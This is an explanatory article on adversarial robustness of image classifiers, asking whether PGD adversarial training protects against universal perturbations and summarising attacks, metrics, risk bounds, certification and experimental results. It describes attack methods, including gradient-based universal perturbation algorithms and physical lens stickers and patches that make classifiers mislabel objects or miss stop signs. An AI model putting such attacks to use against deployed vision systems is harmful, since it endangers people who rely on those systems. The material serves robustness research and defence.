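# Does PGD adversarial training protect against universal attacks?

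## What are per-input and universal attacks, and what does PGD training do?

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making neural networks harder to fool. An image classifier that labels almost every photograph correctly will often fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by training the network on such altered images with their correct labels. The best-known version uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes a separate alteration for each training image. An attacker can also look for a single alteration that makes the network misclassify most images, which researchers call a universal attack. Published results conflict on whether PGD training also protects against universal attacks, partly because the experiments computed and measured different things.

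### Attacking one image

A classifier with weights $\theta$ takes an image $x$, whose correct label is $y$, and assigns a probability to every class. The usual training loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to $y$. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

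The change is a perturbation $\delta$, a grid of numbers as large as the image, which the attacker adds to the pixel values. A budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far any single value may move, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 8$ allows every pixel to shift at once by up to about 3 percent of the full range. The budget is a fairly crude proxy for whether a person would still see the same picture, but it makes experiments comparable.

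Most work on this question also assumes a white-box attacker. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, describe this attacker as one who knows the model's architecture and weights, and can feed in any input and read the outputs and the gradients of the loss. Few real attackers have this much access, but it is close to a worst case, and a defence that withstands it does not depend on keeping the model secret.

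Gradients are what make such attacks cheap. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel value, and the sign of that number shows whether raising or lowering the value increases the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

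FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, in whichever direction increases the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses a linear model to explain how so small a change can flip a label. If a network were linear, with output $w^\top x$ over $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign would shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect grows with the number of pixels while the budget per pixel stays fixed, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. On handwritten digits, with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, FGSM made one of the paper's networks misclassify 89.4 percent of the test images.

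### Many small steps

FGSM trusts the gradient at $x$ over the whole distance $\varepsilon$. Real networks are not linear, so the best direction changes along the way. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed budget. With a per-pixel budget, the projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. If a pixel has the value 100 and $\varepsilon = 8$, the attacker can set it to any value from 92 to 108. PGD starts from a random point in that range, such as 105. Two upward steps of size 2 would move it to 107 and then 109, and the projection would set it back to 108. Later steps can lower it if the gradient changes sign.

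In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's random starting point matters by restarting it 100,000 times around single images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that the experiments cannot rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss that gradient steps fail to reach.

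### Training against the attack

The same paper put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

PGD training aims to choose weights that make the network's worst-case loss small, averaged over the data. The worst-case loss for an image is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. If the average were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network, whatever method an attacker used to find it.

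In practice one training step goes as follows, with the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

1. Draw a batch of images and give each one its own random starting perturbation within $\varepsilon = 8$.
2. Freeze the weights and run seven PGD steps of size 2 on every image separately.
3. Feed the perturbed images through the network with their correct labels and compute the loss.
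4. Take the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
5. Throw the perturbations away. The next batch meets a slightly different network and needs new ones.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the exact worst case, because the gradient taken there is then a descent direction for the min-max problem. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, since real networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

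With seven PGD steps before every weight update, this method takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of clean images correctly, and 45.8 percent when a 20-step PGD attack perturbed each test image separately. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2 percent on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on images from FGSM, an attack that takes less computation, and cut the error under FGSM from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained this way overfit to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and were not robust to PGD.

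Everything in this procedure happens per image. At no point does the network train on one perturbation shared across the data.

### One perturbation for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that shared perturbations exist and are small. Write $k(x)$ for the label the classifier gives to $x$. A universal perturbation is a single $v$ that satisfies

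$$\|v\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_x\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the share of images the attacker is willing to let escape. The important difference from FGSM and PGD is the order of events: the attacker fixes $v$ first, and the image comes afterwards.

Their method for finding $v$ builds on an earlier per-input attack by three of the same researchers, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. DeepFool looks for the shortest move that changes one image's label. For a linear two-class classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ the boundary between the classes is flat, and the shortest move goes straight across it:

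$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

For a network, DeepFool replaces $f$ with its linear approximation at the current point, moves the input the shortest distance to the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then increases the total perturbation by 2 percent to make sure the input crosses the boundary. With more than two classes, each step moves the input to the nearest approximate boundary.

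The universal version starts from $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one by one. If $x_i + v$ already gets a different label from $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it runs DeepFool from $x_i + v$, adds the resulting perturbation to $v$, and projects the sum back into the budget. An addition that changes one image's label may well restore an earlier image's original label, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops when $v$ changes the labels of a large enough share of the set.

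Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built perturbations at $\varepsilon = 10$ from 10,000 images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When added to 50,000 validation images not used to build them, the perturbations changed between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of the predicted labels, depending on the network. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed one network's labels on more than 30 percent of the validation set.

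Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, dropped DeepFool and attacked the average loss directly:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i + v, y_i).$$

Their algorithm draws a batch, averages the loss gradient over it, moves $v$ one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and projects. This is PGD with a different batch at every step and a single perturbation kept throughout. In ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet images on an Inception network, the gradient method took 482 seconds, compared with 9,856 for the DeepFool loop. Its perturbation left the network with 19.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.7 percent for DeepFool's.

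Attacks have improved since then. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, noticed that taking the sign after every batch discards information about the gradient's size. If one batch gives a pixel a gradient of 0.70 and the next gives it −0.01, the two signs cancel, although the first gradient is seventy times larger. They sum the gradients of many small batches before taking the sign. On a 152-layer residual network at $\varepsilon = 10$, their perturbation changed 94.0 percent of labels, compared with 84.0 percent for the original loop. Other researchers train a second network to generate perturbations, but Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, found no significant difference in success between that approach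 and optimising the perturbation directly. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. A model that resists the 2016 loop in testing may therefore still be vulnerable to stronger universal attacks.

### Why the loss needs a cap

The average loss has a flaw as a target. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single image can dominate the sum.

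Suppose there are ten images and two candidate perturbations. The first raises the loss on one image to 50 and leaves the other nine correctly classified, with probability 0.9 on the correct class and a loss of about 0.1 each. The average loss is 5.1. The second lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.05 on all ten images, so all ten are misclassified, and the average loss is 3.0. An attack that maximises the average loss therefore selects the first perturbation, even though it fools only one image and the second fools all ten.

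Shafahi and colleagues therefore replace the loss by

$$\hat L = \min\{L, \beta\}$$

and use $\beta = 9$. With the cap, the first perturbation in the example scores 1.0 and the second still scores 3.0. The cap also redirects the search: an image above it contributes no gradient, so all the effort goes to images that the perturbation has yet to fool. Against an Inception-V3 network on ImageNet, attacks with the cap beat attacks without it. Mummadi and colleagues arrived at the same remedy independently, after describing a "winner-takes-all" tendency in the plain loss. Their cap is far lower, $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.6$, which removes any reward for pushing the correct class below a probability of 0.2. Liu and colleagues still used $\beta = 9$ in 2023.

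A per-input attack doesn't need any of this, because each perturbation is made for a single image. The problem arises only when images share a perturbation, so converting a per-input attack into a universal one without a cap may produce an attack that is weaker than it looks.

### How bad it is without a defence

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues attacked a wide residual network with ordinary training that scored 95.2 percent on clean test images. They computed $v$ from 5,000 training images at $\varepsilon = 8$ and added it to the test images. Accuracy fell to 13.79 percent with PGD-style sign steps and to 9.2 percent with their strongest attack. Both are close to the 10 percent a network would score by putting every image into the same class.

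Accuracy under attack depended a good deal on the optimiser. Two other optimisers, Adam and gradient ascent with momentum, reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 13.30 and 13.08 percent. Plain stochastic gradient ascent, with the same model and budget, reduced it only to 42.56 percent. Testing with that attack alone would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by a factor of three.

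### Why an attacker would want one

A universal perturbation is harder to find than a per-input one and, for the same budget, can never do more damage. But it is more convenient, because the attacker computes $v$ once, in advance, and then only has to add it to each input. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) point out in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that this removes the need for computing power during the attack. The attacker also doesn't need to know the inputs in advance, as long as samples from a similar source are available for computing $v$. Access to the exact model isn't always necessary either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation on VGG-19, and it changed more than half of the labels on each of five other networks.

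For example, someone who wants to fool the classifier behind a camera cannot edit each frame as it comes in, but might be able to put a sticker on the lens. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, made such stickers with an office laser printer and transparent film. A small opaque dot on a lens is so far out of focus that it appears in the image as a soft, see-through blob. They photographed scenes with and without 50 such dots to learn how a printed dot changes a picture, then used a search to choose only the dots' positions and colours, with the colours limited to a set of ten. Each finished sticker had six dots, and the result looks like dust to a casual viewer.

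They filmed objects through the stickers from many angles, 1,000 frames per object and sticker. With one sticker, the classifier recognised a computer keyboard in 271 frames and mistook it for a computer mouse, the class the attackers had chosen, in 548. With another, it mistook a street sign for a guitar pick in 605 frames. Across five such pairs, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen class in 52 percent of frames and the correct class in 27 percent. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, extended the idea to systems that locate several objects in a scene. Their lens patch hid 42 percent of stop signs, while the system still detected about 80 percent of other objects. They assume the attacker can reach the lens, for instance in the supply chain.

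Mummadi and colleagues cite the sticker as a reason to study universal perturbations at all. The match is loose, however. Each sticker targets one class of object, so it is universal over views of keyboards and not over all images. A dot also blends with the scene: a pixel $x$ becomes $(1-a)x + a c$, where $c$ is the dot's colour and $a$ its opacity, so the shift depends on what was there before. And it can be large. At 30 percent opacity, the value in one of the paper's illustrations, a pixel can move by as much as 76 steps out of 255. A defence tested at $\varepsilon = 8$ has not met anything like that. (A universal patch departs further still, since it overwrites a small region of the image completely.)

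### Two ways to measure robustness, and one to be careful with

Most experiments fix a budget and report accuracy. Per-input robust accuracy is the share of test images a model gets right when PGD attacks each one separately. Universal robust accuracy is the share it gets right when every test image receives the same $v$, the strongest available. The 13.79 percent above is a universal robust accuracy.

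Mummadi and colleagues instead fix an error rate, usually 75 percent, and look for the smallest budget at which a universal perturbation reaches it. A larger budget means a more robust model. Their search halves the range from 0 to 255 ten times and runs a 200-step attack at each trial budget. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 93.25 percent clean accuracy scored 14.9, and another undefended network scored 8.4 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

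Each measure gives one point on the curve that relates budget to error, and no formula converts one measure into the other. Results for undefended CIFAR-10 networks show why trying to convert them is risky. The network in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment fails on 86 percent of images at a budget of 8, while the one in Mummadi and colleagues' fails on 75 percent only at a budget of 14.9. The architectures, training details and attacks all differ, and any of these could explain the gap, so comparisons within a paper are much safer than comparisons across papers. On both measures, a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, because it overstates accuracy and the smallest harmful budget.

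Some attacks aim for one particular wrong class. Researchers usually measure them by the targeted attack success rate, the share of images that the model assigns to the chosen class. Weng and colleagues leave out images that truly belong to that class, since those would count as successes even if the attack did nothing.

Older papers mostly report the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds $v$. The 77.8 to 93.7 percent figures on ImageNet are fooling ratios. This measure compares the model's predictions with its own earlier predictions, not with the true labels, so it is not an error rate. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 images right, and $v$ changes 60 labels: 40 that were right and 20 that were wrong, 2 of which become right by luck. The fooling ratio is 60 percent, but accuracy is 32 percent, from the 30 correct answers that survived plus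 the 2 lucky ones. Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy because an attack can raise its fooling ratio by correcting the model's mistakes. The fooling ratio can also make a defended model look better than it is. If a network gets only half of all clean images right and its predictions never change under attack, its fooling ratio is zero, but it is still wrong half the time.

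## Does robustness to per-input attacks guarantee robustness to universal ones?

In principle, robustness to per-input attacks guarantees robustness to universal ones. A per-input attacker may choose any allowed perturbation for each image, including the same one every time. So if no per-input attack within a budget can fool a model, no universal attack within that budget can either. This guarantee is less useful in practice, because most models resist per-input attacks only partly and experiments rarely meet all of its conditions.

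### The order of the risks

Let $S$ be the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that move no pixel value by more than 8. Mummadi and colleagues compare three versions of a model's expected loss, which they call risks:

$$\rho_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

$$\rho_{\text{uni}} = \max_{v \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+v, y)\big]$$

$$\rho_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

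The expected risk $\rho_{\text{exp}}$ is the average loss on unperturbed images. The universal risk $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ is what a universal attack tries to raise, and the adversarial risk $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ is what PGD training tries to lower. The claim is that

$$\rho_{\text{exp}} \le \rho_{\text{uni}} \le \rho_{\text{adv}}.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because, for any $v$ in $S$, the loss at $x+v$ on each image is at most the largest loss that any member of $S$ can cause. Averaging over images preserves this inequality, so the average loss under every $v$ in $S$, including the worst one, is at most $\rho_{\text{adv}}$. The left-hand inequality holds whenever $S$ contains the zero perturbation, since a universal attacker can then leave the images unchanged.

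The argument holds for any loss and doesn't depend on the model being a neural network or the inputs being images. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risks are error rates. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so per-input robust accuracy is at most universal robust accuracy, which is at most clean accuracy.

PGD training lowers $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, which is an upper bound on the universal risk. However, many training runs, including most of Mummadi and colleagues' own, preserve clean accuracy by minimising a mixture $\sigma\rho_{\text{adv}} + (1-\sigma)\rho_{\text{exp}}$, which is not an upper bound on the universal risk. For example, with an adversarial risk of 2.0, an expected risk of 0.2 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the mixture equals 1.1, but the universal risk could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0.

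### How far apart the two can be

Suppose a model classifies four images, A, B, C and D, correctly, and the attacker can choose one of three perturbations, $p$, $q$ and $r$. The table shows the model's predictions under each perturbation.

| Perturbation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| $q$ | right | right | wrong | right |
| $r$ | right | right | right | wrong |

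A per-input attacker fools the model on all four inputs by using $p$ on A and B, $q$ on C and $r$ on D, so per-input robust accuracy is 0 percent. A universal attacker must use the same perturbation on every input. The best choice, $p$, fools the model only on A and B, so universal robust accuracy is 50 percent. The per-input figure is a correct lower bound on universal robust accuracy, but a bound of 0 percent is uninformative.

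The gap can be much larger than that. If each of 1,000 images has its own perturbation that works on that image and no other, per-input robust accuracy is zero, but universal robust accuracy is 99.9 percent. The gap is zero if one perturbation works on every vulnerable image.

A model with higher robust accuracy against per-input attacks can also have lower robust accuracy against universal ones. Suppose $p$ fools a second model on A, B and C, and no perturbation fools it on D. Its robust accuracy is 25 percent against both kinds of attack, while the first model's is 0 percent against per-input attacks and 50 percent against universal ones.

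The guarantee is informative when per-input robust accuracy is close to clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range. It scored 98.8 percent on clean images and 89.3 percent under their strongest PGD attack. If that attack found the true worst case for every image, universal robust accuracy had to lie between those two figures. For their CIFAR-10 network, the range is 45.8 to 87.3 percent, which is too wide to be very informative. Shafahi and colleagues ran their universal attack on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with the same per-input score, and it classified 86.1 percent of images correctly, about 40 points above the lower bound.

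### What the guarantee needs

Per-input robustness guarantees universal robustness only when the universal attack's budget is no larger than the per-input one. Robustness at a budget of 8 also covers universal attacks at 4, because every perturbation allowed at 4 is allowed at 8, but it does not guarantee robustness at 10. Researchers tend to test universal attacks at larger budgets. On ImageNet, as Shafahi and colleagues point out, earlier universal attacks used a budget of 10, whereas per-input attacks often do considerable damage at 2, and per-input defences concentrate on such small budgets. A model that does well in a per-input test at 2 may still fail against a universal attack at 10. Accuracy can also fall abruptly outside the tested range, as the MNIST network's did under PGD soon after the budget passed the one used in training.

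Testing per-input attacks at the larger budget restores the guarantee, but the guaranteed accuracy may then be too low to be useful. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, which defeats every classifier. A universal attacker with the same budget cannot do this, because the shift that makes a pixel grey depends on the pixel's starting value.

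The perturbations must also have the same shape. A universal patch changes only a few pixels, but it may change them by 200 steps or more, so it lies outside the set for a budget of 8. The proof also works for any rule that assigns each image its own perturbation from $S$. For instance, robustness at a budget of 8 covers a dot on a camera lens as long as its opacity stays below about 3 percent, since it then shifts no pixel by more than 8.

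Per-input robust accuracy must reflect the true worst case, not just the worst perturbation an attack found, and this is the condition experiments most often miss. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, at the same perturbation budget throughout, scored 56.1 percent under FGSM, 50.0 percent under seven PGD steps and 45.8 percent under twenty. Stopping at FGSM would have put the floor for accuracy under universal attacks at least ten points too high. Their MNIST network went from 93.2 percent under one run of 40 steps to 89.3 percent under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Each of these numbers is an upper limit on per-input robust accuracy, so none is strictly a floor for accuracy under universal attacks. Mummadi and colleagues, who use the inequality in training, likewise require the attacks to come close to the optimum.

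Even with a perfect optimiser, PGD can also miss errors, because it maximises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. Suppose there are three classes, and one perturbation leaves the correct class with probability 0.40 and the others with 0.30 each. The model is still right, with a loss of 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, which makes the model wrong, but with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss selects the first perturbation, so the image is counted as robust.

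Finally, both accuracies must refer to the same inputs. PGD training lowers the adversarial risk on the training images, and that risk bounds the universal risk only on those images. Likewise, a lower bound on accuracy measured on CIFAR-10 test photographs is not guaranteed to hold for frames from a particular camera.

### When the universal attack wins

Sometimes a universal attack lowers accuracy further than a per-input attack at the same budget and on the same images. This can't happen if both attacks find the true worst case, so the per-input attack must have missed successful perturbations within its budget, including the universal perturbation $v$.

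Shafahi and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images. Its accuracy was 95.2 percent under FGSM but 51.0 percent under their universal attack, so FGSM failed on at least 44.2 percent of the test images even though an allowed perturbation would have worked. PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.0 percent.

The usual explanations are that the per-input attack may be weak, with too few steps or a badly chosen step size, or that the network may mask its gradients, so that they point attacks in unhelpful directions. Shafahi and colleagues mention that after FGSM training the gradient can be very small near unmodified images, which gives a one-step attack little useful information. A universal attack computes its gradients at images already perturbed by $v$ and averages them over a batch, so it may still find a direction that works.

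Running the per-input attack with more steps and more random restarts helps distinguish a weak attack from gradient masking. If the per-input attack then beats the universal one, it was probably too weak before. If it still loses, masking becomes more likely, and attacks that use no gradients are a better test. In either case, the evaluation can be improved with little extra compute by also testing $v$ on every image and counting the image as misclassified if either perturbation fools the model. This combined attack fools the model on at least as many images as $v$ does. But a per-input attack that beats the universal one may still be far from the worst case, since both may be weak.

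### Proving robustness for a particular network

Attacks can only lower the estimate of a model's robustness, so establishing a guaranteed minimum requires a proof that covers every allowed perturbation. Programs called verifiers produce such proofs. One simple method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range it could take, such as 92 to 108, then computes the range of values each neuron could reach, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the label. The computed ranges are wider than the true ones, so a network may be robust on an image even if the verifier cannot prove it.

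A certificate of this kind for one image also holds against universal perturbations, by the same argument as before. The share of images with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on universal robust accuracy. The bound is loose because the certificates also cover attacks that use a different perturbation for every image.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, tightened it by keeping track of the shared perturbation. Their method starts from the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class $j$. Existing software supplies a lower bound on image $i$'s margin that is linear in the perturbation:

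$$m_{ij}(x_i + v) \;\ge\; a_{ij}^\top v + b_{ij} \quad\text{for all } \|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

A per-input verifier now minimises each bound separately, which gives $b_{ij} - \varepsilon\|a_{ij}\|_1$, and certifies the image if the result is positive for every wrong class. Zeng and colleagues instead look for the single $v$ that leaves the fewest images with all their bounds positive:

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{j \ne y_i}\big(a_{ij}^\top v + b_{ij}\big) > 0\Big].$$

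A toy case with two images, one pixel and a budget of 8 shows what this gains. Suppose the margin is at least $4 + v$ on the first image and at least $4 - v$ on the second. Taken separately, each bound can fall to −4, so neither image gets a certificate and the floor on accuracy is 0 percent. But the first bound reaches zero only if $v$ is −4 or lower, and the second only if $v$ is 4 or higher. No single $v$ can do both, so the model must get at least one image right, and the floor rises to 50 percent.

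With many images and classes, the search becomes a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of whole-number variables depends on the number of images and classes, not on the size of the network, which keeps the problem manageable. Exact verification is NP-hard even for one image and a small network, so the linear bounds are a necessary compromise.

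Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods on PGD-trained networks, using 100 random images in each of three runs. The training budget was 32 for the MNIST networks and 8 for the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Budget tested | Certified separately (%) | Certified jointly (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, Conv-small | 16 | 94.7 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, Conv-small | 32 | 34.7 | 44.3 |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer | 16 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
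| MNIST, Conv-4-layer | 32 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| MNIST, Conv-big | 16 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| MNIST, Conv-big | 32 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | 1 | 43.3 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | 3 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | 1 | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gain is largest, almost 13 points, where the per-input verifier certifies about half of the images. It is small where nearly every image already passes, and zero where the linear bounds are too loose to certify anything. Both rows with zero gain are for the larger network in their group, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that looser bounds may explain why larger networks are harder to certify.

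These certificates cover only the images in the sample, while an attacker cares about images still to come. Zeng and colleagues also bound the difference. With probability at least $1-\xi$ over the choice of $n$ images, accuracy on the whole population is at least the certified figure minus $t$, under every allowed universal perturbation, where $t$ solves

$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t) - 4t = \frac{4}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\xi}.$$

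At 90 percent confidence, $t$ is about 11.5 points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. An allowance this small can cover infinitely many perturbations because the proof only has to compare sample and population for one of them, the perturbation that is worst for the population. The certified figure is a minimum over all perturbations, so it can't exceed the sample's certified accuracy under that one. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, 1,000 images were enough to show with 90 percent confidence that universal robust accuracy is above 84.73 percent at a budget of 6.

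Verifying a whole test set jointly takes too much computation, but Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, prove that verifying small groups gives a valid bound. They split the test set into groups of five, compute a lower bound on each group's accuracy under its own worst shared perturbation, and average the results. A single $v$ for the whole test set can't reduce any group's accuracy more than that group's own worst perturbation does, so the average is a lower bound on accuracy over the whole test set. With groups of one, this is the per-input certificate. Mummadi and colleagues use a similar chain of bounds for training. To bound each group's accuracy, Xu and Singh use RACoon, which they describe, along with another later verifier called RaVeN, as more precise than Zeng and colleagues' method. Verifying the CIFAR-10 test set still took about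 11 hours per network on a desktop computer with one graphics card. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues considered networks of the size used for ImageNet too large to verify.

For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8, the certified lower bound on robustness to universal perturbations was 0.0 percent, compared with 39.88 percent for a network that Xu and Singh trained specifically for certification. PGD training lowers the loss at the perturbations it finds but does nothing directly to keep a verifier's bounds tight, so the bounds may fail even on a fairly robust network, and the zero does not show that a devastating universal perturbation exists. Neither proofs nor attacks have established where the true figure for networks of this kind lies between 0.0 percent and the 86.1 percent that survived Shafahi and colleagues' attack.

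## What happens when PGD-trained image models face universal perturbations?

On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network loses almost no accuracy to a universal perturbation at its own training budget. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a wide residual network trained with Mądry and colleagues' recipe, using a universal perturbation computed from 5,000 training images at a budget of 8. Its accuracy fell from 87.25 to 86.1 percent, whereas the same method had reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 9.2 percent.

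The researchers also ran per-input attacks on both networks.

| Attack, at a budget of 8 | Accuracy with ordinary training (%) | Accuracy with PGD training (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.2 | 87.25 |
| Universal perturbation | 9.2 | 86.1 |
| FGSM on each image | 13.3 | 56.2 |
| 20-step PGD on each image | 0.0 | 45.8 |

The last figure matches the result that Mądry and colleagues reported for their own network.

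The two networks differ most in how much accuracy a universal perturbation removes compared with per-input ones. On the ordinary network, per-input PGD removes all 95.2 points of accuracy and the universal perturbation removes 86, about 90 percent as much. On the PGD-trained network, per-input PGD removes about 41 points and the universal perturbation removes 1.15, about 3 percent as much. PGD training shrank the set of images an attacker can flip, but many remain, and this attack found no single perturbation that flips many of them together. The ordering of the risks guarantees only 45.8 percent accuracy under universal perturbations.

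In another of the paper's experiments, Shafahi and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image on the ordinary network and applied these to the PGD-trained network, which then scored 84.1 percent. The universal attack was weak enough that it did slightly less damage than this, even though it had full access to the PGD-trained network.

The 86.1 percent is still only an upper limit, and it comes from one network and one family of attacks. The same attack succeeded against the FGSM-trained network, which is somewhat reassuring, but this experiment doesn't show whether a stronger universal attack would lower the figure by another 2 points or another 20.

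### How large a perturbation the networks withstand

Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test used budgets no larger than 8. Mummadi and colleagues went further by measuring the smallest universal budget that causes 75 percent error.

The 36 CIFAR-10 networks all started from a 20-layer residual network with ordinary training. Each was trained for another 65 passes through the data, with a four-step PGD attack on each image, using one of nine training budgets between 2 and 26 and one of four values of $\sigma$, the weight of the adversarial images in the loss. The ImageNet experiments used 200 of the classes, a larger residual network, 30 passes and five PGD steps. The table shows the runs with the most weight on adversarial images ($\sigma = 0.9$ on CIFAR-10 and $\sigma = 1$ on ImageNet).

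| Training budget | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: universal budget for 75% error | ImageNet subset: clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet subset: universal budget for 75% error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No PGD training | 93.25 | 14.9 | 77.57 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 91.45 | 32.9 | 74.83 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 88.54 | 38.9 | 71.84 | 23.9 |
| 8 | 82.97 | 50.6 | 66.72 | 28.9 |
| 14 | 76.35 | 58.3 | 60.38 | 30.1 |
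| 22 | 70.14 | 64.5 | 57.23 | 32.1 |
| 26 | 68.20 | 59.8 | 55.19 | 32.4 |

Training with a small budget gives some protection with little loss of clean accuracy. A budget of 2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on the ImageNet subset, and it more than doubles the universal budget an attacker needs. At a training budget of 8, both networks lose between 10 and 11 points and withstand perturbations about 3.4 times as large as they would without adversarial training. Larger budgets add little protection for the accuracy lost, especially on ImageNet, where going from 8 to 26 lowers clean accuracy by another 11.5 points and adds only 3.5 steps to the universal budget needed.

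Putting more weight on clean images recovers some clean accuracy but weakens protection against universal perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at a training budget of 8, $\sigma = 0.3$ gives a network with 84.02 percent clean accuracy, one point more than $\sigma = 0.9$, but the universal budget an attacker needs drops from 50.6 to 40.6. On ImageNet at the same training budget, $\sigma = 0.5$ recovers 4.8 points compared with $\sigma = 1$, and the universal budget drops from 28.9 to 17.9.

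An error rate of 75 percent is close to the 90 percent that random guessing among ten classes gives. A network that misclassifies 70 percent of images at a universal budget of 30 would still count as withstanding the attack. The score therefore can't confirm or contradict Shafahi and colleagues' 86.1 percent at a budget of 8. The two datasets also aren't directly comparable, because random guessing among 200 classes gives 99.5 percent error.

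A budget of 50 is also a fifth of the pixel range, and Mummadi and colleagues note that the universal perturbations that fool their hardened networks are clearly visible. Visibility matters less to an attacker who only needs the classifier to fail than to one who needs to go unnoticed.

### Upper bounds and odd entries

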